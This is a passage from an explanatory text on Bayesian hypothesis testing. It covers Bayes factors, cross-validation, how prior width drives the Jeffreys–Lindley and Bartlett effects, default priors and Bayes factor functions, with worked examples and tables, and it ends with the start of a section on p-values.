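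In one of Good's examples, a die is either fair or loaded so that it shows a six one third of the time. A six is twice as probable with the loaded die, so each six adds about 3 decibans in favour of loading. Any other number is 4/5 as probable with the loaded die, so it subtracts about 1. If the die is loaded, the total rises by about 0.36 decibans a throw on average, and the expected total reaches 20 decibans, a Bayes factor of 100, after about 56 throws. If the die is fair, the total falls by about 0.31 decibans a throw on average. Good credits Turing with the general result that the expected weight of evidence for a true hypothesis is never negative.

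### Comparing hypotheses that are both false

We can use a Bayes factor to compare the forecasts of two hypotheses without assuming that either is true, just as we can compare two weather forecasters by their log scores even if neither understands the atmosphere. Kass and Raftery give this as a reason to be interested in the predictive reading. This reading is close to Philip Dawid's 1984 "prequential" (predictive sequential) approach, in which the purpose of statistical inference is to make sequential forecasts.

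Suppose that a coin's true chance of heads is 0.6, and we compare the hypotheses that it is 0.5 and 0.9. The average log score per toss is −0.69 for 0.5 and −0.98 for 0.9. Because 0.5 forecasts the tosses better, the Bayes factor will favour it more and more strongly as the tosses continue, even though the coin is not fair.

The posterior probability of a hypothesis is harder to interpret when every candidate hypothesis is false. Some statisticians conclude that Bayes factors are suitable only when one of the candidates is true. Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019), in *Rejoinder*, reply that this objection would also rule out ordinary priors on parameters. In a mouse study they describe, a tumour transplant succeeds only if k genes are all present, which has probability (1/2)^k. We can treat k as an unknown parameter of one model or as the label of ten separate models, and the calculation is the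 same. Their argument works against critics who accept posterior distributions for parameters but reject them for models. However, a reader who sees a probability of 0.99 for one of two false models could still think that model is almost certainly true.

*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich et al., 2020) reports, with examples from macroeconomics and neuroscience, that posterior model probabilities often concentrate almost entirely on one model even when other measures of fit show little difference. One reason this can happen is that log scores add up across observations. If one model gives each observation a probability only 1% higher than another does, the Bayes factor after 1,000 observations is about 21,000.

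Van Doorn, Aust and colleagues (2023), in *Bayes Factors for Mixed Models*, find the charge of overconfidence puzzling. In their example, a computer generates five successes, using either a chance of success of exactly 1 or a chance drawn from a uniform distribution. The Bayes factor of 6 in favor of the chance of 1 follows directly from probability theory. But one of the two hypotheses in this example is known to be true, and critics doubt that this holds in real applications. When both hypotheses are false, a large Bayes factor still correctly measures the difference in total scores, but moving from that difference to near-certainty about one model needs a defense.

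### Beating a bad rival

A blog post by Wagenmakers, Gronau and Wolf Vanpaemel, *The Butler, The Maid, And The Bayes Factor*, shows that a large Bayes factor can favor a hypothesis that predicts the data poorly. In 2016, they were testing a statistics program with data on 12 zombies, all hungry. The Bayes factor was 13 in favor of the hypothesis that every zombie is hungry (θ = 1) over a uniform prior from 0 to 1. When they changed the hypotheses to θ = 0.25 and a uniform prior from 0 to 0.25, the Bayes factor was still 13, and they at first suspected a programming error.

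The program was right. If θ is exactly a, the probability of n successes in a row is a^n. If θ has a uniform prior from 0 to a, the probability is

(1/a) × ∫ θ^n dθ = a^n/(n + 1), integrating from 0 to a.

The ratio is n + 1, whatever a is. This follows from the sequential forecasts for success, which are a/2, 2a/3, 3a/4 and so on under the uniform prior. They rise towards a but never reach it, so the hypothesis that θ is exactly a always has the higher forecast.

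If a billion zombies are observed and all are hungry, the Bayes factor for θ = 0.25 over the uniform prior from 0 to 0.25 is 1,000,000,001, or 90 decibans. This evidence for θ = 0.25 is overwhelming only because the uniform prior predicted the data even worse. Under θ = 0.25, each zombie had only a one-in-four chance of being hungry, so θ = 0.25 loses to θ = 1 by about 6 billion decibans.

The post's title refers to a murder with two suspects, a butler and a maid. The butler's brand of body spray is on the weapon, which counts against him. Fingerprints that match neither suspect should make a detective doubt that either did it, but they don't change the Bayes factor between the two.

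We therefore also need to check absolute fit, that is, whether a hypothesis could plausibly have produced data like those observed. A common method is the posterior predictive check, in which we fit the model, use it to simulate many new data sets, and compare these with the real one. With θ = 0.25, each simulation of a billion zombies would give about 250 million hungry ones, rarely off by more than 30,000, so none would look remotely like the real data. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality in the behavioural and brain sciences* uses Bayes factors to measure support for its hypotheses and posterior predictive checks to assess the fit of every model.

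The check has to measure the right feature of the data. In Morey and colleagues' sequence 010101010101, half the digits are ones, as expected from a fair coin, and we detect the alternation only if we count the switches between 0 and 1. There are 11 switches, the maximum possible, and the probability of getting that many with a fair coin is 1 in 2,048.

A failed check shows that something is wrong but doesn't supply a better hypothesis. Gronau and Wagenmakers recommend refining the models or developing new theories, and then comparing them on new data. The new data matter because a model revised to fit the old results did not forecast them.

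### Cross-validation

Many statisticians prefer to score a model's forecasts after fitting it to data. They use cross-validation, which fits the model to part of the data and scores its forecasts for the rest. Leave-one-out cross-validation leaves out each observation in turn and forecasts it from the others. These forecasts are posterior predictive, since they average over the posterior distribution for θ given the other observations.

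In the earlier example of heads, heads, tails, if we leave out either head, one head and one tail remain, and the uniform prior gives a forecast of 1/2 for heads. If we leave out the tail, the forecast for tails is 1/4. The product of the three forecasts is 1/16, compared with 1/8 for the fair coin. The ratio of these products, 1/2, is a "pseudo-Bayes factor" and is lower than the Bayes factor of 2/3. For 61 heads in 100 tosses, the pseudo-Bayes factor for the uniform prior is 4.2, between the Bayes factor of 1.4 and the maximised likelihood ratio of 11.5.

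The pseudo-Bayes factor forecasts each observation from all the others, including later ones. Gronau and Wagenmakers object that this amounts to predicting the past from the future. The products of these forecasts also can't be probabilities assigned in advance, because they don't always sum to 1. For three tosses under the uniform prior, they sum to 1.22 over the eight possible sequences.

*Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection* (Gronau and Wagenmakers, 2018) shows that the method can give only weak support to a true general law, however much data there is. If every one of n zombies is hungry, the Bayes factor for "all zombies are hungry" against the uniform prior is n + 1. The pseudo-Bayes factor, its leave-one-out counterpart, never exceeds 2.72. After seeing n − 1 hungry zombies, the uniform prior's forecast for the one left out falls short of certainty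 by only about 1/n, so the total shortfall over all n forecasts stays roughly constant. With another common prior, which puts more weight near 0 and 1, the pseudo-Bayes factor falls from 2 after one hungry zombie towards 1.65 as n grows.

When exactly half of a coin's tosses are heads, the pseudo-Bayes factor for a fair coin against the uniform prior also never exceeds 2.72. The Bayes factor grows from 8 after 100 tosses to about 80 after 10,000.

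In *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection"* (2018), Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues answer that they do not recommend this version of the method, and that statisticians should stop looking for a single number that determines the decision. They prefer stacking, which combines the forecasts of several models using the weights that give the best leave-one-out score. Gronau and Wagenmakers tried stacking on 10 heads in 20 tosses, with three hypotheses that put θ below 0.25, between 0.25 and 0.75, or above 0.75. The middle hypothesis had a posterior probability of 0.99 but a stacking weight of zero. An equal mixture of the other two gave each left-out toss a probability of 0.498, compared with 0.479 for the middle hypothesis alone.

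The mixture is a sensible way to produce forecasts, but its weights don't measure how well the data support each hypothesis. Someone who needs to predict the next observation has good reason to use cross-validation, but the bound of 2.72 is a serious defect for someone testing whether a law holds.

### The marginal likelihood as an average of cross-validation scores

Fong and Holmes showed that the log marginal likelihood exactly equals the sum of the cross-validation scores for every size of held-out set, from one observation to all n. To compute the score for size p, we hold out p observations, forecast each of them from the other n − p, and average the log scores over the held-out observations and over every possible choice of the p.

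The table gives these averages for heads, heads, tails.

| Tosses left out | Tosses used for training | Average log score, uniform prior | Average log score, fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.924 | −0.693 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.868 | −0.693 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Total | | −2.485 | −2.079 |

The totals are again the logarithms of 1/12 and 1/8. With n observations there are 2^n − 1 possible held-out sets, far too many to score separately in most studies, but the marginal likelihood integral accounts for all of them at once.

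Van Doorn and colleagues take this result to mean that the Bayes factor is the only coherent form of cross-validation. They are right in Fong and Holmes's sense of coherence, which requires that neither the order nor the grouping of the data affect the total. But the result doesn't show that everybody should want this average, because it includes forecasts made from little or no training data. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) calls it "a bit odd" to hold out as much as the entire data set. A researcher who has 100 observations and wants to predict the next one may not care how well the model would have predicted after training on only three.

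### How much the early forecasts should count

Fong and Holmes share this concern. They calculate that 10% of the terms in the marginal likelihood come from forecasts trained, on average, on less than 5% of the data. The term with no training data depends entirely on how well the analyst chose the prior.

They illustrate the problem with 100 simulated observations scattered around a straight line with a slope of 0.5. One model is a constant, and the other allows a slope with a normal prior centred on zero. The table shows how the comparison changes as the prior's standard deviation increases. Positive numbers favour the straight line, and the last column is scaled up to 100 observations so that the two can be compared.

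| Standard deviation of the prior on the slope | Difference in log score, all forecasts | Difference in log score after training on 10 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 3.25 | 3.41 |
| 1 | 2.56 | 3.03 |
| 100 | −1.99 | 2.89 |

With the widest prior, the Bayes factor favours the wrong model by about 7 to 1. Increasing the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 100 lowers the straight line's total log score by 4.55, and all but about 0.13 of this loss comes from forecasts based on fewer than ten observations. After ten observations, the width of the prior hardly affects the model's forecasts.

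Fong and Holmes therefore suggest using some of the data, such as 10% or 50%, for "preparatory training" and scoring only the later forecasts. The result then depends on which observations are used for training, so they average over many random choices. For the 61 heads, averaging the log scores over every choice of ten training tosses raises the factor in favour of the uniform prior from 1.4 to about 2.0.

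Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, argue that the two kinds of score measure different things. The marginal likelihood measures how probable the data were under the prior, not how well the fitted model will predict new data. A model with a vague prior can make poor early forecasts but learn quickly and then predict well. In their experiments with neural networks, a higher marginal likelihood sometimes went with worse predictions on new data. As a partial remedy, they propose a conditional marginal likelihood, which also leaves out the early forecasts.

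However, Lotfi and colleagues think the full marginal likelihood is right for testing fixed hypotheses. Their example is the irregular orbit of Mercury. General relativity allowed very little variation in the orbit, while rivals such as an undiscovered planet could have accommodated many different orbits. Fitting the rivals to the observations before scoring their forecasts would remove most of this difference. Testing a theory means scoring what it predicted in advance, including the early forecasts, where a vague theory scores poorly because it spreads its probability over many outcomes.

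Gronau and Wagenmakers defend the early forecasts on similar grounds. They say that theories in psychology often concern the size of a parameter, and that researchers can express this in a model through its prior. They also point out that a prior can be the posterior from earlier data, so critics who accept forecasts from a posterior have no general reason to reject forecasts from a prior. When the prior is in doubt, they recommend repeating the analysis with several plausible ones.

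These replies are convincing when the prior expresses the theory, as in Haldane's *Primula* example. They are much weaker when an analyst chose a wide prior for convenience. Nobody who suspects that an ordinary coin is biased thinks a 95% chance of heads is as plausible as a 55% chance, so the uniform prior's early losses count against a hypothesis that nobody held.

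## How the prior on the parameters decides what is predicted

A coin's chance of heads lies between 0 and 1, so a prior on it can't spread beyond that range. Most measured quantities have no such limits. The average difference between two treatments could be 0.1, 10 or 10,000 units, and someone who says only "there is a difference" still has to decide how much prior weight to give each size. The effect of that decision is easiest to see with the normal distribution, because the Bayes factor then reduces to a short formula.

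### A formula for a normal mean

Suppose n measurements follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean μ (mu) and a known variance of 1. Under H0, μ is exactly 0. Under H1, μ has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation τ (tau), so τ sets the typical size of the effect under H1.

The sample mean varies around μ with a standard error of 1/√n. Let z be the sample mean divided by this standard error, or √n times the sample mean. Under H0, z has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Under H1 its mean is also 0, but its variance is larger, because μ itself varies. The variance of the sample mean is then 1/n + τ², and multiplying by n gives a variance of 1 + nτ² for z. If we write k for nτ², the two predictive densities are

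under H0: exp(−z²/2) / √(2π)

under H1: exp(−z²/(2(1 + k))) / √(2π(1 + k))

Dividing the first by the second gives the Bayes factor for H0:

BF01 = √(1 + k) × exp(−z²k / (2(1 + k)))

The quantity k is the prior variance divided by the squared standard error, so it measures how wide the prior is compared with the precision of the data.

With 50 measurements, a mean of 0.283 and τ = 0.8, z is 2 and k is 32. The predictive distribution of z is 5.7 times as wide under H1 as under H0, so the density at z = 0 is 5.7 times as high under H0. This is the first factor, √(1 + k), and it always favours H0. The second factor corrects for the distance of the result from zero. Between z = 0 and z = 2, the density falls to 14% of its peak under H0 but only to 94% under H1, a ratio of 0.144. Multiplying 5.7 by 0.144 gives a BF01 of 0.83, which favours H1 very slightly.

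The next table keeps the data fixed and changes only τ.

| Prior standard deviation τ | BF01 for z = 2, n = 50 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.63 |
| 0.245 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 96 |
| 1,000 | 957 |

### Ever wider priors

In the lower rows, each tenfold increase in τ multiplies BF01 by about ten. The second factor stays above exp(−z²/2), which is 0.135 here, but the first grows without limit as τ increases. A wide enough prior therefore makes any data favour H0. Even with z = 5, a result so extreme that it would occur in fewer than one in a million studies if H0 were true, BF01 passes 1 when τ reaches about 38,000.

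This again results from averaging over the prior. When τ is 100, less than 1% of the prior lies between −1 and 1, and the rest covers values of μ that would almost never produce a sample mean of 0.283. The Savage–Dickey ratio gives the same result, because as τ grows, the posterior density at 0 approaches a fixed positive value while the prior density there approaches zero.

Maurice Bartlett pointed out this limit in 1957, in a comment on a paper by Dennis Lindley. Lindley had spread the prior evenly over an interval but left the interval's width out of the formula. Bartlett restored it and remarked that an infinite width gives the "silly answer" that H0 is certain. *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Wagenmakers and Ly, 2021) shows that Jeffreys had reached the same conclusion in 1935. Jeffreys wrote that if the range of possible values is effectively infinite, no number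 of observations would ever let us infer a systematic difference. He later argued that merely suggesting a parameter might be zero implies some presumption that it is fairly small.

*Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* (2017) notes that some authors call this effect Bartlett's paradox and others call it the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Lovric (2025), in *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is*, uses "Jeffreys–Lindley paradox" only for the case where the sample grows and the p-value stays fixed, and prefers "Bartlett's anomaly" for the effect of a wider prior on fixed data. He points out that an analyst could use the anomaly to "prove" any null hypothesis by choosing a vague enough alternative.

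To avoid this problem, Bartlett suggested that the prior could become narrower as the sample grows, with τ proportional to 1/√n, because people who plan large samples usually expect small effects. This keeps k constant in the formula. But BF01 can never exceed √(1 + k), so a true null hypothesis could never gain strong support, however large the sample. Wagenmakers and Ly consider this the main objection. They add that researchers also collect large samples because they have the money or because online surveys are cheap, and that in observational studies nobody planned the sample size.

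In 1993, Christian Robert tried another remedy. He let the prior odds of H1 rise with τ to offset the fall in the Bayes factor for H1, so that the two effects cancelled in the posterior odds. According to Lovric, the result was close to the classical p-value, but Robert later described the approach as mathematically flawed. It also oddly requires a person to become more confident in H1 merely because H1 has become vaguer.

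### A flat prior over all values

A prior that gives every value of μ the same positive density, c, has infinite total weight over an infinite line, whatever c is. Statisticians call such a prior "improper" because it isn't a probability distribution, though it may seem more neutral than one that requires choosing τ.

An improper prior is often harmless in estimation. The posterior density is the likelihood times c, divided by the integral of the likelihood times c, so c cancels. In a test, H0 has no matching c, so the constant stays in the Bayes factor:

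BF10 = c × √(2π/n) × exp(z²/2)

For z = 2 and n = 50 this is 2.6 × c. Setting c to 1 gives mild support for H1, and setting it to 0.01 gives 38 to 1 for H0. The idea of "no value favoured" gives no basis for choosing c. If μ were a length, a density of 1 per centimetre would give H1 a marginal likelihood 100 times as large as a density of 1 per metre. The Bayes factor is therefore undefined, which is worse than being sensitive to the prior. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, treats this as a problem within Bayesian statistics, separate from the conflict with classical tests.

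Jeffreys used an improper prior for parameters that appear in both hypotheses, such as an unknown variance. If the same constant multiplies both marginal likelihoods, it cancels in their ratio. Robert (2015) argues in *The expected demise of the Bayes factor* that even this justification is weak, because the two hypotheses have separate parameter spaces and sharing a symbol does not make the parameter the same. In a regression, for example, the coefficient of one variable usually changes when a second variable enters the model. The usual practical defence is that a shared improper prior gives usable answers in standard tests, but this defence is not available for the parameter under test.

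### The width at which the verdict flips

An analyst who avoids absurdly wide priors still has to choose τ, and ordinary choices can land on opposite sides of 1. Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, proves that this is possible whenever z is above 1 or below −1. When k is 0, H1 is the same as H0 and BF01 is 1. The slope of the logarithm of BF01, as k increases, is

(1 + k − z²) / (2(1 + k)²)

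This is negative until k reaches z² − 1 and positive afterwards. BF01 therefore dips below 1, reaches its lowest point and then rises without limit, crossing 1 exactly once on the way up. Lovric calls the value of k at the crossing the flip point, k*. Setting the Bayes factor to 1 and taking logarithms gives

(1 + k*) × ln(1 + k*) = z² × k*

For z = 2, k* is about 49.4, which with 50 measurements corresponds to a τ of about 0.99. A prior with τ = 0.8 gives a BF01 of 0.83, which favours H1, while one with τ = 1.5 gives 1.47, which favours H0. Lovric regards both priors as reasonable and calls the reversal a conflict within Bayesian inference itself. If z is between −1 and 1, the Bayes factor does not flip, and every normal prior centred on zero favours H0.

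The second column below gives Lovric's flip points for 50 measurements. The third, calculated from the same formula, gives the strongest support for H1 that any choice of τ can produce.

| z | τ at the flip point, n = 50 | Largest possible BF10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.34 | 1.2 |
| 1.96 | 0.91 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 2.2 |
| 2.5 | 3.20 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 12.72 | 18.2 |

The mathematics is right, but "opposite conclusions" is too strong for the case of z = 2. Starting from even odds, the two analysts would give H0 probabilities of 0.45 and 0.59, so both should call the data inconclusive. With z = 3, the same two priors give Bayes factors of 13.7 and 8.1 in favour of H1. With 50 measurements, the Bayes factor would favour H0 only if τ were above 12.7, which means expecting a typical effect to be about a dozen times the standard deviation of the measurements. Under ordinary priors, reversals therefore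 happen mostly when the data are weak.

That is less true of large studies. Lovric's second example has 5,000 measurements and a z of 1.96, so the sample mean is 0.028. BF01 is 0.62 when τ is 0.05 and 20.7 when τ is 2, and many readers would call the second value strong evidence for H0. Under the wider prior, a typical effect is about 70 times as large as the observed one. Lovric concludes that a Bayes factor does not summarise the data alone, whereas statisticians who use p-values at least agree on the number. His first point follows directly from the definition of the marginal likelihood, but whether it is a defect is still disputed.

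### A small effect that counts for the null

The standard Bayesian test of a mean uses a Cauchy prior, a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails than the normal, and Jeffreys set its scale to 1. Robert accepts that there is an argument for the heavy tails but finds none for the scale, which has "no particular reason to be set to 1". He is also uneasy that the prior is used only for testing. A researcher who decides that an effect exists then needs a different prior on the same parameter to estimate its size.

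Robert prefers to replace the test with an estimate. He treats each observation as coming from one hypothesis with probability α and from the other with probability 1 − α, then computes a posterior distribution for α. This removes the need for prior probabilities on the hypotheses and permits improper priors on their shared parameters. However, α describes how best to mix two models, which may not be what someone wants to know when asking whether one law holds for all the data.

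In the Data Colada blog post *If you think p-values are problematic, wait until you understand Bayes Factors*, the behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn (2019) imagines an economist, Milton, who predicts that a higher minimum wage will raise unemployment by between 1% and 10%. Unemployment rises by 1%. A Bayesian colleague gives each effect in Milton's range the same weight, computes a Bayes factor and concludes that the data support the hypothesis of no effect, even though the observed rise is within the range Milton predicted.

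Whether the test does this depends on the standard error, which the story doesn't give. With a standard error of half a percentage point (z = 2), the data favour "no effect" by 1.9 to 1. With a third of a point, they favour Milton's prediction by about 4 to 1. If he had predicted "between 1% and 2%", even the less precise estimate would have favoured that prediction by more than 4 to 1. Simonsohn also claims that a prediction of anything from −50% to +50% would always lose. That prediction would lose if the estimate were an imprecise 1%, but an estimate of 3% with a standard error of half a point would favour it by over 800,000 to 1.

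Still, the example shows a real feature of the method. In a Bayes factor, the weight that Milton gave to effects of 5% or 9% counts against him even if the result fell inside his predicted range.

Simonsohn's other example concerns a theory that doesn't predict the size of an effect. Psychologists have found that people who first consider a high number (an "anchor") then give higher estimates. Suppose a researcher wants to test this with river lengths and finds that anchors had shifted guesses about door heights by 0.8 standard deviations on average. They base H1 on that figure, run the study and find a shift of 0.24 standard deviations, with a p-value below 0.0001. Simonsohn says that the Bayes factor then supports the null, although the study has refuted only the idea that anchors shift guesses about rivers as much as guesses about doors.

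The details of H1 also matter here. Suppose the p-value is exactly 0.0001 and the effect has a normal prior centred on 0.8. If the prior's standard deviation is 0.1, the data favour the null by about 84 to 1. If it is 0.4, which allows that rivers may differ a good deal from doors, the data favour H1 by more than 110 to 1. The data favour the null only if the researcher was very confident that the effect would be close to 0.8.

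The complaint has more force against priors that nobody chose for the problem at hand. In *The Default Bayesian Test is Prejudiced Against Small Effects*, Simonsohn (2015) applied the default test to an experiment in which Facebook users saw pictures of friends who had voted. The pictures raised voting by 0.39%, with a p-value of 0.02, but the Bayes factor was 35 to 1 for no effect. In the normal formula, that p-value gives that Bayes factor only if the prior is about 520 times as wide as the standard error. Simonsohn also simulated studies just large enough to give a significant p-value half of the time. The default test wrongly supported the null in about 5% of them when the true effect was 0.64 standard deviations, and about five times as often when it was 0.28.

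### Small effects as the sample grows

Part of this pattern is temporary. *All about that "bias, bias, bias" (it's no trouble)* (2015), a reply to Simonsohn, explains that when the true effect is small, more data at first slightly increase the support for the null, but later favour the alternative. For example, if τ is 1 and the true mean is 0.1, the typical Bayes factor, found by averaging its logarithm over possible samples, favours H0 by 2 to 1 after 10 measurements and by 3.7 to 1 after 100. The two hypotheses are almost level after 500. The typical Bayes factor favours H1 by nearly 8 to 1 after 1,000 measurements and by about 800 to 1 after 2,000.

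Huisman (2022), in *Are P-values and Bayes factors valid measures of evidential strength?*, argues that if the null is false, more data should strengthen the evidence against it, and that a measure that can move the other way is not a valid measure of evidence. P-values meet this requirement in the normal model, but Bayes factors do not when both the effect and the sample are small.

His requirement assumes that evidence can count for or against the null without comparison to an alternative. A Bayes factor compares forecasts, and after 100 measurements a forecast of zero is closer to a true mean of 0.1 than most forecasts under a prior with τ = 1. As the data accumulate, the posterior under H1 concentrates near 0.1 and its forecasts become better than those of H0. The early support for the null is misleading about whether μ is exactly zero, but it correctly shows which hypothesis has predicted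 better so far.

### A different prior is a different prediction

Defenders of Bayes factors reply to all these examples that changing the prior changes the hypothesis. Morey and colleagues point out that "the mean is not zero", like "this coin is odd", predicts nothing until somebody attaches a prior. Dienes and McLatchie (2017), in *Four reasons to prefer Bayes*, agree that a theory must give each effect size a probability before anyone can judge its predictions. Rouder, Morey and colleagues describe the significance test as offering a "free lunch" because it lets researchers test a null without saying much about the alternative, and they argue that a valid test requires researchers to specify the alternative.

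Morey and colleagues illustrate this with two teams who test the same null hypothesis, that men and women do not differ in working memory. Team A gives the difference a Cauchy prior, which peaks at zero. Team B uses a prior with two humps, because differences between the sexes in other mental tasks tend to be moderate when they exist. If the observed difference is 0.2 standard deviations, the data favour equality by 3.0 to 1 under Team A's prior and 4.0 to 1 under Team B's. If it is 0.5, they favour a difference by about 2 to 1 under Team A's prior and 3 to 1 under Team B's. Morey and colleagues compare this variation to the ordinary variation between laboratories that test the same idea with different experiments. Readers can interpret both results as long as each team states its prior.

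This reply works well when a theory specifies the size of an effect. Suppose a drug company says its treatment lowers blood pressure by about 20 points, and a large trial finds a fall of 1 point. That result should count against the company's claim, even if 1 point is distinguishable from zero. A critic might object that the trial was not a fair test of the claim that "the drug has some effect", but that is a different hypothesis, which made a different prediction.

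Morey and colleagues go further and say that the Bayes factor depends on the prior no more than any other Bayesian method, because a posterior distribution is itself a set of comparisons between parameter values and the full model. This is algebraically correct, but in practice the difference in sensitivity is large. With z = 2 and n = 50, changing τ from 1 to 100 moves the posterior mean of μ only from 0.277 to 0.283 but multiplies BF01 by 95. Someone who reports a Bayes factor therefore has to choose the width of the prior much more carefully than someone who reports only estimates.

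The reply is weakest when the theory doesn't predict the size of the effect. Many psychologists share the claim that higher anchors lead to higher guesses, but none of them can derive a distribution of effects from it. Two who choose different values of τ are formally testing different hypotheses, but neither cares about the particular τ, and their readers want to know about the shared claim. If one gets a BF01 of 0.6 and the other gets 20, it is true that they asked different questions, but readers learn nothing about anchoring from that.

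In such cases, a result bears on the shared claim only if it holds under every reasonable prior. Otherwise, the claim is too vague for these data to test. There is usually some information about the effect's size, however. A percentage can't exceed 100, an effect that nobody has noticed in daily life is unlikely to be huge, and related studies give a rough idea of what to expect. This is often enough to rule out a τ of 100, but seldom enough to choose between 0.3 and 1.

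Simonsohn suggests avoiding the average by comparing zero with a single value, the smallest effect that would matter. In Milton's case, with a standard error of half a percentage point, the data favour an effect of 1% over no effect by 7.4 to 1. The Bayes factor is then a likelihood ratio with a simple dividing line, since any estimate above half the chosen value favours the effect. Dienes and McLatchie object that researchers rarely believe in one precise effect size. Their objection matters if the ratio is meant to update researchers' beliefs, but less if researchers only want to know whether the data are closer to no effect or to the smallest effect that would matter.

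### Default, unit-information and informed priors

Most published Bayes factors use a default prior. For a comparison of means, this is usually a Cauchy distribution centred on zero for the effect divided by the standard deviation of the data. The popular programs JASP and BayesFactor set its scale to √2/2, or about 0.707, so half of the prior lies between −0.707 and 0.707. About 18% lies within 0.2 of zero, and about 22% is on effects larger than two standard deviations, which are very rare in psychology. The default therefore puts a lot of probability on large effects, which explains Simonsohn's results.

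A default scale makes studies comparable and prevents researchers from choosing a scale after seeing the results. The choice is still arbitrary, but it comes from the software instead of the individual researcher. For z = 2 and n = 50, Lovric finds that a Cauchy scale of 0.6 gives a BF01 of about 0.9, the standard 0.707 gives almost exactly 1, and a scale of 1 gives about 1.3.

The unit-information prior has a more principled width. It contains as much information about μ as a single measurement does, so τ equals the standard deviation of the measurements. In the normal example τ is 1, so k equals n and BF01 is approximately √n × exp(−z²/2). This is the Schwarz approximation again, so anyone who uses the BIC to compare such models is using roughly this prior. Its weakness is that the width comes from the noise in the measurements and has no connection with the theory. If a laboratory buys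 a less precise instrument, the prior becomes wider, even though beliefs about the size of the effect have not changed.

Another default method builds the prior from part of the sample. An improper prior often becomes proper after a few observations, so an analyst can use those for training and compute the Bayes factor on the rest. This removes the undefined constant, much as Fong and Holmes's preparatory training removes the poor early forecasts. Morey and colleagues warn that the data then help define the hypothesis being tested. They accept such methods when the result corresponds to some plausible proper prior, because the Bayes factor then still measures the evidence between two hypotheses that a person could hold.

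Lindley disliked default priors. Morey and colleagues quote him as saying that we need the scientist's prior, "not the statistician's", and that no scientist who thinks about what a parameter means ends up with an improper prior. Such an informed prior comes from earlier studies, known limits on the quantity, or the theory itself, as in Haldane's *Primula* example. It gives the Bayes factor its clearest meaning, but specifying it takes work. If a model has hundreds of parameters, some of them hard to interpret, a scientist may have no useful opinion about most of them.

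### Reporting the whole range

Since no single prior width is right for everyone, many guidelines ask researchers to show how the Bayes factor changes with the prior. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to compute the Bayes factor under a range of priors, typically by varying the prior's scale. This is almost instant for a simple test of means, but recomputing the marginal likelihood at each setting can require a prohibitive amount of computation for complex models. The paper proposes a method that requires less.

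The range of τ needs limits, because Bartlett's limit guarantees that some values of τ favour H0 as strongly as anyone likes, and a plot that admits them all can't be used to judge the evidence. With z = 2 and n = 50, a researcher who can defend values of τ from 0.2 to 1 would report a BF01 between about 0.45 and 1. The evidence is weak throughout that range, and this conclusion is more secure than any single value of BF01 because it doesn't depend on which of those τ values is chosen.

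Bayes factor functions, which Valen Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2023, make the curve the result. In *On Bayes factor functions*, Datta, Guha and colleagues (2025) label the horizontal axis with a hypothesised effect size instead of an abstract scale. For each effect size, they construct a prior that peaks at that size in both directions and calculate the Bayes factor from the test statistic. The prior density is zero at an effect of exactly zero, so H1 does not overlap with H0 as it does under a Cauchy or normal prior. Because the method needs only a test statistic and a sample size, it also works on published studies whose raw data are unavailable.

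In their example, z is 1 and n is 100, so the observed effect is 0.1 standard deviations. When the hypothesised effect is near zero, H1 and H0 make nearly the same prediction, so the Bayes factor is close to 1. The Bayes factor in favour of the null exceeds about 2.7 when the hypothesised effect is above 0.12, about 20 when it is above 0.32 and about 150 when it is above 0.5. Milton and his colleague could both use such a curve, because it would show strong evidence against large effects and almost none against small ones. A single Bayes factor would show only that the data favoured the null.

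The shape of the prior matters as well as its width. For the same data, a normal prior with a τ of 0.5 gives a BF01 of only 3.2, because it puts much of its weight on effects near zero that predicted the result well. A Cauchy prior would need a scale of about 2.6 standard deviations to give a BF01 of 20. Datta and colleagues see the sharper contrast under their two-humped prior as an advantage. When the null is true, the evidence for it grows exponentially in √n under their prior, but only with √n under a normal or Cauchy prior. But the two-humped prior also rules out most effects much smaller than the hypothesised one, so a true effect of 0.1 also counts heavily against a hypothesised effect of 0.5.

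Reporting the highest point of such a curve as the Bayes factor means choosing the prior that suits the data best, which is a mild version of choosing the best-fitting parameter value. For z = 2 and normal priors centred on zero, this procedure would always give 2.2 to 1 for H1, even when the hypothesis the researcher held had predicted the data worse than the null.

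## What a p-value computes instead

Computing a p-value requires a test statistic, which ranks the possible results from less to more extreme, and the probability of each result under the null hypothesis, H0. It doesn't require a prior or an alternative hypothesis.

### From a test statistic to a tail area

For 100 tosses of a coin, an obvious test statistic is the distance between the number of heads and 50, the average number from a fair coin. This distance is 11 for both 61 heads and 39 heads, so these totals are equally extreme. Totals from 40 to 60 are less extreme, and totals below 39 or above 61 are more extreme.

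H0 gives each total a probability, so it also gives each distance one. The p-value is the sum of the probabilities of all distances of 11 or more:

p = P(39 heads or fewer) + P(61 heads or more) = 0.0176 + 0.0176 ≈ 0.035

Statisticians call this sum a tail area, because the extreme results lie in the tails of the distribution. The table gives the p-values of some other totals.

| Totals | Distance from 50 | Probability of this distance under H0 | p-value |
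|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.0796 | 1 |
| 45 or 55 | 5 | 0.0970 | 0.37 |
| 40 or 60 | 10 | 0.0217 | 0.057 |
| 39 or 61 | 11 | 0.0142 | 0.035 |
| 38 or 62 | 12 | 0.0089 | 0.021 |
| 30 or 70 | 20 | 0.00005 | 0.00008 |

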